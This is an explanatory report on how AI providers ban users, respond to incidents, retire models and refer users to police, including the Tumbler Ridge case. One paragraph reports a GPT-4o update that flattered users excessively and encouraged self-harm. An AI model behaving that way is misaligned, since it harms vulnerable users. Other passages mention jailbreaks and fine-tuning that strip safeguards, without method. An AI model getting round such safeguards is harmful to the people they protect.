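# Bans, incident response and model retirement: how AI providers act after release

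## What can a provider still do once a model is in use?

AI providers are companies that develop AI models and offer them to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are three of the largest. Each provider publishes a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of its models. After releasing a model, the provider still decides which users to ban, how to respond when the model causes harm, and when to withdraw it from service. How far it can carry out those decisions depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

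A trained model is a large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. Most users never have the weights. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, it goes to a data centre, where servers run the model for OpenAI and send back the answer. OpenAI can therefore record questions, refuse them, or change which model answers them, none of which it can do when someone else runs a copy of the model on their own hardware.

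### Five ways to reach a model

People use models through the provider's own app, through its programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests, through another company's product built on the model, through a cloud company that resells access, or by downloading the weights. The provider can see and control less with each of these routes, roughly in that order.

| Route | What the provider can see | What the provider can switch off |
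|---|---|---|
| Its own app | The account and its conversations | The account, or the model for everyone |
| Its programming interface | The customer's account and, by default, recent prompts and outputs | The customer's access, or the model |
| A business customer's product | The business customer's traffic; single users only if the customer labels them | One labelled user, or the whole business customer |
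| A cloud company that resells access | Depends on who operates the service; on Amazon Bedrock, no prompts or outputs | The model, by asking the cloud company |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing directly | New downloads from its own page, but no existing copy |

In its own app, the provider runs the model, manages the account and keeps the conversations for a time. Anthropic's consumer subscriptions already had a retention period before the company tightened its rules for businesses in June 2026, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester. OpenAI runs account-level safety checks in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API.

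Software developers who use the programming interface have accounts too, often in a company's name. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of their traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that label requests or outputs as allowed or suspect. Some customers are approved for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs. OpenAI can still cut off such a customer and, on models with strong hacking abilities, stop a suspicious request as it arrives, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. The main thing OpenAI loses is the ability to review these customers' past prompts and responses.

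Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, argues that skilled attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. The company had begun to require 30 days of data retention with Claude Fable 5, released in June. Many regulated businesses had difficulty with this rule, so Anthropic proposed a plan under which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems scan them, and the customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, review whatever the systems flag.

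When a company builds its own product on a provider's model, the provider receives every request from that one organisation and may not know how many people are behind them. OpenAI recommends that these business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each user, made by scrambling an email address or internal ID, that lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. The identifiers are optional, but without them OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access if its traffic looks like an attempted cyberattack. If the customer supplies them, OpenAI may instead revoke access for the individual user, after human review and warnings. That block holds only if the customer stops the person from signing up again under another name.

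When a provider offers its model through a cloud company, the provider may not run the model itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to Claude and other models through a service called Bedrock. AWS staff operate the accounts that hold the models, and the models' providers cannot enter those accounts. AWS also runs its own abuse detection and, under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, can suspend a customer's access to any model or to all of Bedrock.

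Anthropic tried to see more of this traffic in June 2026, when its policy page *Covered Models* extended the 30-day retention rule to every platform that offered Fable 5, including cloud platforms. Bedrock customers who wanted the model had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, although no provider had seen Bedrock traffic before, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Critics such as the cloud security researcher Chris Farris objected that this removed the main reason to buy through Bedrock. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic no longer receives the traffic. AWS stores it for up to 30 days and may review it.

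Anthropic also needed AWS's help to stop the model. On June 12, three days after launch, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive, InfoQ reported. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry among the platforms that Anthropic operates itself. Whether Anthropic needs AWS to cut off a customer who buys Claude through Amazon can therefore depend on which service the customer uses. Retirement dates can differ too, since AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives separate ones for Bedrock.

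### Why nobody can recall released weights

Some providers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases to show how this limits what a provider can do afterward. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

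A developer cannot remotely shut down a model that someone has downloaded, because the model runs without contacting the developer. Taking down the download page makes the model harder to find, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them. A provider that hosts its model can fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will install the update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

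Anyone who holds the weights can also remove any filter the developer shipped with the model and, with some further training, known as fine-tuning, weaken the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls a developer has when it hosts a model, including monitoring, rate limits, revoking access and discontinuing the model, and adds that each is lost "with respect to that copy". The qualification matters because some people will use even an open-weight model through a hosting company, since large models need expensive hardware. That company can monitor those users and revoke their access, but the developer cannot unless it is also the host.

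Developers can partly make up for being unable to monitor downloaded models directly. They can build a watermark into the text a model generates, or a fingerprint into the model itself, so that investigators can trace a modified version to its source. They can also watch the modified versions that people post in public, and guess how downloaded models are misused from the abuse they see on similar hosted ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reviews these methods and concludes that they do not fully replace direct monitoring. At best they give information to a developer, who can then do little to the copy in question.

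For many users this permanence is part of the attraction. A laboratory with its own copy can repeat an experiment years later, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and no provider can retire the model that either one uses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* acknowledges these benefits and opposes open release only for the most capable tier of models. Nobody in this debate seems to claim that recall is possible, but people disagree about how dangerous a model has to be before the impossibility of recall should rule out release. Casper and colleagues suggest staged release as a partial solution, in which a developer restricts access at first so that it can discover unexpected uses before release becomes irreversible.

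### Slow, suspend, retire, close

For models that a provider or its partner does host, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sorts the available controls into a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms. One of them, an "off-switch", gathers four powers:

- slowing a customer's access after detecting misuse or a worrying capability
- suspending a particular customer or workspace
- ending a model version on a published timeline, with notice to customers
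- closing the whole platform in specified catastrophic conditions

Providers can slow a customer's access with rate limits, which cap how many requests the customer may send. Anthropic's published limits, for example, range from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of customers to 4,000 for a high tier. Lowering a suspect customer's limit restricts high-volume use but keeps the service running while staff investigate. Suspending the account ends the risk from it, but also stops any legitimate work the customer was doing.

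Ansari rates the off-switch "currently deployable", meaning only that a major provider has a commercial version of the underlying technology in production. The rating assumes an ordinary user and a cooperative company operating the model. Ansari rates the off-switch inadequate against a state that runs models on its own servers, because nothing the state does passes through the provider's platform. These are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty mechanisms. However, the conclusion about states follows almost directly from how the off-switch works.

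The evidence for the four powers is uneven. Ansari cites Anthropic's published steps for slowing, suspending and terminating access, and OpenAI's published notice periods for retiring models, but cites no provider's procedure for closing a platform in a catastrophe. The list also doesn't include the immediate withdrawal of a single model without notice as a separate power, although Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way in June 2026.

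### One case, three decisions

After releasing a model, a provider can still take three kinds of action: acting against a user, responding to an incident, and withdrawing the model.

Suppose a small firm sells a coding assistant built on a provider's model, and a classifier flags the firm's account for writing malware. Nearly all of the malware requests in the logs carry one user's safety identifier. The provider could block that identifier, warn the firm, or suspend the firm's account, which would also cut off a few thousand programmers who have done nothing wrong. Any such penalty, from a warning to a permanent ban, is called an enforcement action, and the user or the firm may appeal by asking the provider to review it.

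Two days later a hospital reports an attack that used the same code. This is an incident, meaning an event in which a model, or someone using it, causes harm or comes close to doing so. The provider has to work out what happened, whether other accounts were involved, whom to warn and whether the law requires a report. The ban does little to help, since the attacker already has the code.

The investigators then find the jailbreak, the prompting method that got past the model's safeguards, and discover that it works for anyone using the newest version. A better classifier might block it. If not, the provider has to consider returning to an earlier version or shutting the model down completely, and either choice would affect customers who have no connection to the firm or the hospital.

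Mistakes in these decisions harm different people. A wrongful ban hurts one customer, a slow incident response hurts the attacker's next victims, and an unnecessary withdrawal breaks products all over the world. Providers can also make each decision without the others. They ban people for attempts that harmed nobody, and they retire old models when nothing has gone wrong. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, the provider would have had no account to ban and no way to withdraw the model, though it could still have helped to investigate and warned others.

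### Words for withdrawing a model

A provider can withdraw a model in several ways. A *rollback* replaces the version in use with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and users keep a working service throughout. *Taking a model offline* stops all access to it at once, though the provider may be able to restore it later. Anthropic did this on June 12, and it now lists both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as active.

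A planned withdrawal has two stages. *Deprecation* is the announcement of an end date for a model that still works. *Retirement* is when the model is withdrawn and ordinary requests to it start to fail. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on November 23, 2026 and set its retirement for January 22, 2027. Until then, customers can still use the model but are expected to move to another. OpenAI labels a retired model "shutdown", and AWS labels it "end-of-life". Anthropic also uses the label "legacy" for a model that will get no more updates but does not yet have an end date.

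Retiring a model ends its general availability, but not necessarily all use of it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers can in some cases pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

*Decommissioning* goes further than retirement. It means ending a model's service for good and dealing with the systems, records and people that depended on it, such as software that still sends requests to the old name, logs an investigator may need, and researchers halfway through a study. The provider also has to decide what to do with the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving them for the long term and hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point.

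## How do providers find violations, choose penalties and correct mistakes?

Providers act against users far more often than they withdraw models. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year. Staff could not read the conversations behind that many bans, so providers use software to search for violations first, and staff review some of what it finds. The provider then chooses a penalty, may tell the user why, and may reconsider if the user appeals.

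### How violations come to light

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists hash matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models as automated tools. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The provider compares the hash of each uploaded image with a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse images, so it can recognise those images without anyone looking at them. The method rarely errs, but it finds only material already in the database. A blocklist works similarly for words or web addresses.

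Classifiers can judge material that isn't on any list. Anthropic's are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to spot one type of violation, and several can run on the same conversation as it happens, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of the company's reports to the US child-protection clearinghouse came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet in any database. OpenAI uses reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, but doesn't explain what it uses them for. They cost more per item than a simple classifier, so they make most sense for flags that depend on context.

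Some violations don't show in the content. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on a network of dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks the profiles chatted with at least 25,000 people, who paid for in-app coins to keep talking. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme.

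Anthropic therefore also looks at metadata, meaning information about an account rather than what its user writes. Much of this work targets proxy services, which open accounts in bulk under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, and resell access to people and companies that Anthropic does not serve. A disposable email address or a virtual payment card is weak evidence on its own, but thousands of new accounts that share such features are much more suspicious, even if every prompt they send looks harmless.

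People outside the company also find some violations. OpenAI takes reports from users and other outsiders, and tells them whether it acted "as appropriate". It also gets leads from other companies. Meta, which owns Facebook, told it about an account, probably Russian, that was writing articles on African politics for fake news pages. OpenAI investigated and banned the account, and Meta banned the pages.

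### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can be very accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is committing a serious violation. Its detector catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 violators | 9,500 | 500 |
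| 99,990,000 other accounts | 99,990 | 99,890,010 |

Of the 109,490 flags, 9,500 (under 9%) are correct. Innocent accounts outnumber violators by about ten thousand to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than there are violators. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban ten or eleven innocent users for each violator.

Human review can reduce wrongful bans but not eliminate them. If each flag took five minutes to review, again an invented figure, reviewers would need about 9,100 hours, or a year's work for five or six people, which a large company can afford. If they correctly judge 95% of the flagged violators and 95% of the flagged innocent users, they will ban about 9,000 violators and 5,000 innocent users, so more than a third of the bans will still be wrong. Reviewers also have no past prompts to check when a customer has zero data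 retention.

A second automated check can reduce the number of flags that people have to review. If it passes on 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones, about 9,000 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones remain, so 90% are correct. This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the first classifier wrongly flags a crime novelist's drafts, the second may well do the same.

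The result also depends on how common the violation is. If 1 account in 100 were a fake sign-up, the same detector would flag 950,000 fakes and 99,000 genuine users, so about 91% of its flags would be right. Automatic bans are therefore easier to justify for mass fraud than for a rare and serious offence, though in this example they would still shut out the 99,000 genuine users.

Anthropic has published one error rate, for its classifiers that detect distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Anthropic may still block a legitimate request and charge the customer for it.

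That rate applies to each request, and some customers send many. If the rate is exactly 0.1% and errors are independent, a developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a heavy user. The Chinese business outlet 钛媒体 reports in *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans, that Anthropic may reduce the usage allowance of accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning, or ban them.

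It is hard to establish how much of this review people do. OpenAI writes only that its team "may review flagged content". In describing the process, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the share of bans that a person approved beforehand.

### Which penalties providers use

OpenAI's published list of penalties goes well beyond bans:

- warning the user about a possible violation and its consequences
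- limiting or ending access to its products
- preventing the user from sharing particular content
- blocking certain search results
- restricting a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that users build and share, or removing it from OpenAI's store
- deleting posts on OpenAI's forums or restricting access to them

OpenAI considers legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations when it chooses a penalty. It doesn't publish how it weighs these factors, so users can't predict whether a second violation will bring another warning or a ban.

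Anthropic lists fewer penalties: warnings, suspension and termination of access. In practice it can also take milder measures, such as blocking a single request. It can also demand proof of identity when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from a country it does not serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

Penalties also cost the provider money. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it limited or ended their access. 钛媒体 puts this at roughly $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The company warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported. Earning this much from violators gives a provider a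 reason to be slow in finding them, though nothing reported from the filing suggests that Anthropic delayed bans for the money. Anthropic expects the share to shrink because it expanded its detection systems in August and September.

### Banning linked accounts together

Organised abusers rarely depend on one account. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam that the company named Operation "Date Bait". The scammers, very probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, "Klub Romantis", and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

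On Telegram, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies that ran on OpenAI's API. A "mentor" then pressed each victim to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "tasks". Finally, the scammers invented extra fees to extract one larger payment and blocked the victim once it arrived. They also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. Some workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

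OpenAI banned the cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. If it had banned only one of the two, the scam could have continued, either through staff working by hand or through the automated part. OpenAI doesn't say how it connected the accounts, although the scammers had asked ChatGPT how to integrate OpenAI's API. It estimates, based mainly on what the scammers typed, that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It could not verify their claims of thousands of dollars a day.

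Banning accounts one at a time works badly against a network that can replace them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, and Anthropic remarked that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place", as AI News reported. An individual can also open a new account after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after OpenAI banned the first one.

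Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them all at once. But after it banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Some of these also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so accounts on one proxy network evidently do not necessarily belong to one organisation.

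Wrongly linking accounts can harm more people than wrongly flagging one user. If a provider mistakenly connects an employee to a banned network, it may shut out the whole company. Proxy services also use API keys (secret codes that give software access to an account) stolen from legitimate businesses. In one case, hackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account stops such an attack but also punishes the business whose key was stolen.

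Providers can also make abuse less profitable. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. This is the company's estimate of its own defences, but it suggests that a provider can limit how much data a network of accounts collects without finding every account.

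### What the appeal figures can and cannot tell

After OpenAI penalises someone, it "may" notify them with details and reasons. The user can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support service and add information, which OpenAI may consider when it reassesses the case. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the penalty. On its page, OpenAI sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't promise that a different person will look at the case, but it warns that misuse of the complaints process can itself lead to penalties.

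Anthropic also accepts appeals, and it publishes totals every six months. The series begins with Anthropic (2025), which covers the second half of 2024.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | about 4% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | about 3% | 1.4 |
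| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | about 3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | about 11% | 3.7 |

The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals. The 11% covers only bans that someone contested, so it isn't the share of all bans that were wrong. In the first half of 2026, there was one appeal for every 29 bans. Someone who opened 5,000 accounts with stolen cards has little reason to appeal, which would make contested bans more likely than average to be wrong. On the other hand, many innocent users probably give up or move to a competitor, and the 11% leaves out their bans.

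The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether the ban was right. 钛媒体 describes an appeal template that members of a Chinese web forum shared in 2024, in which the user claims to be an American who had to use a proxy while on a business trip to China. One user adapted it and got an old account back. Anthropic also reviews its own decisions, and some users whose appeals it rejects may be telling the truth.

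These figures leave a wide range for the number of wrongful bans. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes in that half-year, fewer than 4 in 1,000 bans were wrong. If all bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. Roughly nine in ten appeals failed, which could happen even if nearly all the bans were correct. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), instead took the failures as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand people wrongly than let one violator through. Anthropic could narrow the range by having independent reviewers recheck a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

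From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and the appeals against them both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold, so a larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous. Users may also have become better at writing appeals. Anthropic has not published anything that would show which of these happened.

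### The unexplained jump of 2026

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump from 1.45 million bans to 11.4 million. Its description of the grounds for a ban widened before the jump. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy. For the second half, when the total was still 1.45 million, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions.

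Fraudulent accounts are the most plausible cause. Proxy services open thousands of them, and from April 2026 Anthropic asked some users for a passport or other official identity document, according to 钛媒体. 新智元 mentions someone who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. The ban can't have been based on what the user asked Claude, so it probably came from an automatic check on sign-ups.

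The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has described account for tens of thousands of banned accounts, under 1% of the 11.4 million total. Most proxy customers may simply be people in China who want to use Claude, but Anthropic doesn't break down its bans by reason. It also doesn't give the number of accounts in use, so some of the increase may come from Claude's growing popularity. Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September, too late to affect these figures.

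### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's transparency page explains its process but gives no worldwide total of bans, appeals or reversals. The company does publish spreadsheets for the European Union, broken down by type of violation, method of detection and type of penalty. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. The figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's bans, because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a "suspended" user may only have received a warning. One piece of content can also produce several entries, for example if OpenAI both removes it and closes the account.

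OpenAI's threat reports are more informative about method, since each describes in detail how one group operated. But OpenAI chooses the cases, and a company will naturally choose ones in which it caught somebody. Anthropic warns that the cases in its reports are unusually notable or new and don't represent typical misuse.

There is even less to compare for Google, because its European report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot.

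### What European law gives a banned user

These European reports exist because of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries. Article 17 of the DSA also requires a service that stores users' content to give a "statement of reasons" when it restricts a user for illegal content or for breaking its terms. The statement must state the facts behind the decision, the legal or contractual ground, whether automated tools were used, and how the user can challenge the decision.

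Article 20 also gives users at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. The company may not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Under Article 21, a user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside dispute body, whose decision does not bind either side.

The last two rights apply only to "online platforms", which store content and spread it to the public at the user's request. This describes a GPT in OpenAI's public store or a post on its forum well, but a private conversation with a chatbot much less so. A user who loses an account over private chats may therefore have a weaker right to complain than someone whose public GPT is removed.

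The companies' reports give some idea of which features they consider covered. OpenAI's covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT's web search, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic's covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but its overview doesn't list them. Neither report includes the programming interface (API), so a developer who loses access to it probably has to rely on the contract.

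The DSA imposes heavier duties, such as outside audits, on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has formally designated them. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million such users in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic said it was well below the threshold for the six months to October 2025. Users' rights to be given reasons for a decision and to complain about it don't depend on this threshold.

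### How much to tell a banned user

Many users who complain about bans object to how little the provider tells them. In early October 2026, Claude users in Russia began to report that Anthropic had closed their accounts. The notices mentioned suspicious signals that pointed to a rule violation, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One user had paid $200 a month for more than a year.

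Later that month, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports, users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that they had lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Its published rule is to ban accounts that fail the identity check, but these users say they completed it. The notices did not name a rule, so the users cannot tell whether they have a mistake to correct.

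Developers in China report similar experiences. One programmer said that a whole team had been using Claude to restructure its software and lost two weeks of work along with the account. The team submitted its business licence and got a standard rejection letter. Another user appealed the loss of a paid subscription and was told only that the account had broken the usage policy, not which clause.

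In November an anonymous poster on the web forum Hacker News claimed that Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated quality tests had looked like an attempt to harvest Claude's answers. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) points out that no evidence supports any of this, since the poster never published Anthropic's message.

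The other reports deserve caution too. People who feel wronged are more likely to post, and someone using Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve has good reason not to mention it. 钛媒体 describes a user in mainland China who lost an account after more than a year because Anthropic's system judged its owner to be under 18. The user found this absurd, and admitted that a ban for being in China would have been easier to accept. In such a case, the stated reason can be wrong even though the account did break the rules, and a user who won an appeal on age would still be violating the location rule.

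Providers have a serious reason to say little, because abusers test their defences systematically and a precise explanation would help them. Anthropic caught one AI company sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the tricks that worked in a much larger operation. Less than four hours after Anthropic published an account of its distillation defences in October 2026, a Chinese AI blogger pointed out that ordinary users could also read it as advice on avoiding bans.

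But Anthropic published that account, so it evidently thinks some disclosure is worth the risk. Most of the complainants want to know which rule they broke, which is far less useful to an abuser than knowing the signal that led to detection. A proxy operator with thousands of fake accounts already knows that it is breaking the rules. The DSA's duty to give reasons similarly covers ordinary users, but not deceptive commercial content sent in high volume.

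The distillation accusation on Hacker News is a harder case, assuming it happened as described. The accused company already knew the charge, so naming the rule would not have helped. To clear itself, it would need to know which requests had looked suspicious so that it could match them to its test records. But if the company was copying Claude, it could use the same list to learn which requests to disguise next time.

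## When should a provider report a user to the police?

Banning a user doesn't warn anyone outside the company, so when a user seems likely to hurt someone, the provider also has to decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI considered reporting a ChatGPT user in British Columbia but decided not to. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge.

### Three kinds of disclosure

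When a provider learns of child sexual abuse material on its service, US law requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that forwards reports to police. The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, but OpenAI and Anthropic search for it anyway. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports, according to its *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic filed 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking, or an imminent risk to a child.

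Governments also ask for data. In the same six months, OpenAI received 620 requests for "non-content" data, such as a user's name or log-in records, and 146 for content, such as conversations. It also received 28 emergency requests, which police can make when they believe a life is in danger. These figures count all requests, whether or not OpenAI handed over any data. Anthropic publishes its counts in separate half-yearly reports, and as of July 2026 the latest covered the second half of 2025.

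In a police referral, the provider tells law enforcement about a user without being asked. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI refers more people than it did before Tumbler Ridge, or how many of the referred users were dangerous. The company has hundreds of millions of users, so it refers roughly one in a million, or fewer, each quarter.

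| Disclosure | What prompts it | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse reports | The provider learns of the material | 126,597 (January–June 2026) | 15,079 (January–June 2026) |
| Legal requests | A government agency asks | 794 (January–June 2026) | Separate half-yearly reports |
| Police referrals | The provider's own judgement | Over 200 (July–September 2026) | No total on its transparency page |

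Anthropic has not published a threshold for referrals either, according to the consultant Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). The company filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats users made in conversations with Claude, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026).

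### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, the user in British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They debated a referral, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

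OpenAI banned the account and didn't contact the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. From what it could see at the time, OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed her.

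On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot eight people dead, six of them at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then killed herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that she also injured 27 people. OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public and then gave it to the police.

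About ten days after the attack, reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed the 2025 ban. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a local newspaper for the company's failure to alert the police.

### How OpenAI loosened its criteria

O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, followed a meeting with Canadian ministers two days earlier and describes a more flexible test. OpenAI no longer expects a conversation to include the target, weapon and date of an attack, because someone planning one may never tell a chatbot all three. Its staff can refer a user who leaves out these details if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that, under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered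 that account today.

That judgement is easy to make after the attack. A fairer test would be to give reviewers Van Rootselaar's conversations mixed with those of other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content, without telling them which user became a killer. This would also show how many of the other users the reviewers would refer to the police.

OpenAI may have loosened its referral criteria before the attack, since it had begun working with the experts "several months" before the letter. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, including Van Rootselaar's, which OpenAI says would have qualified for a referral under the looser criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention a recheck.

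OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of how sensitive its automated systems should be.

### The lawsuits

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in California over the shooting (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs include victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the province. Witnesses announced 30 suits in early September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province announced its own suit on September 21.

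In their most serious allegation, the plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who read the conversations in the June 2025 review thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leadership rejected the review team's advice, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these claims.

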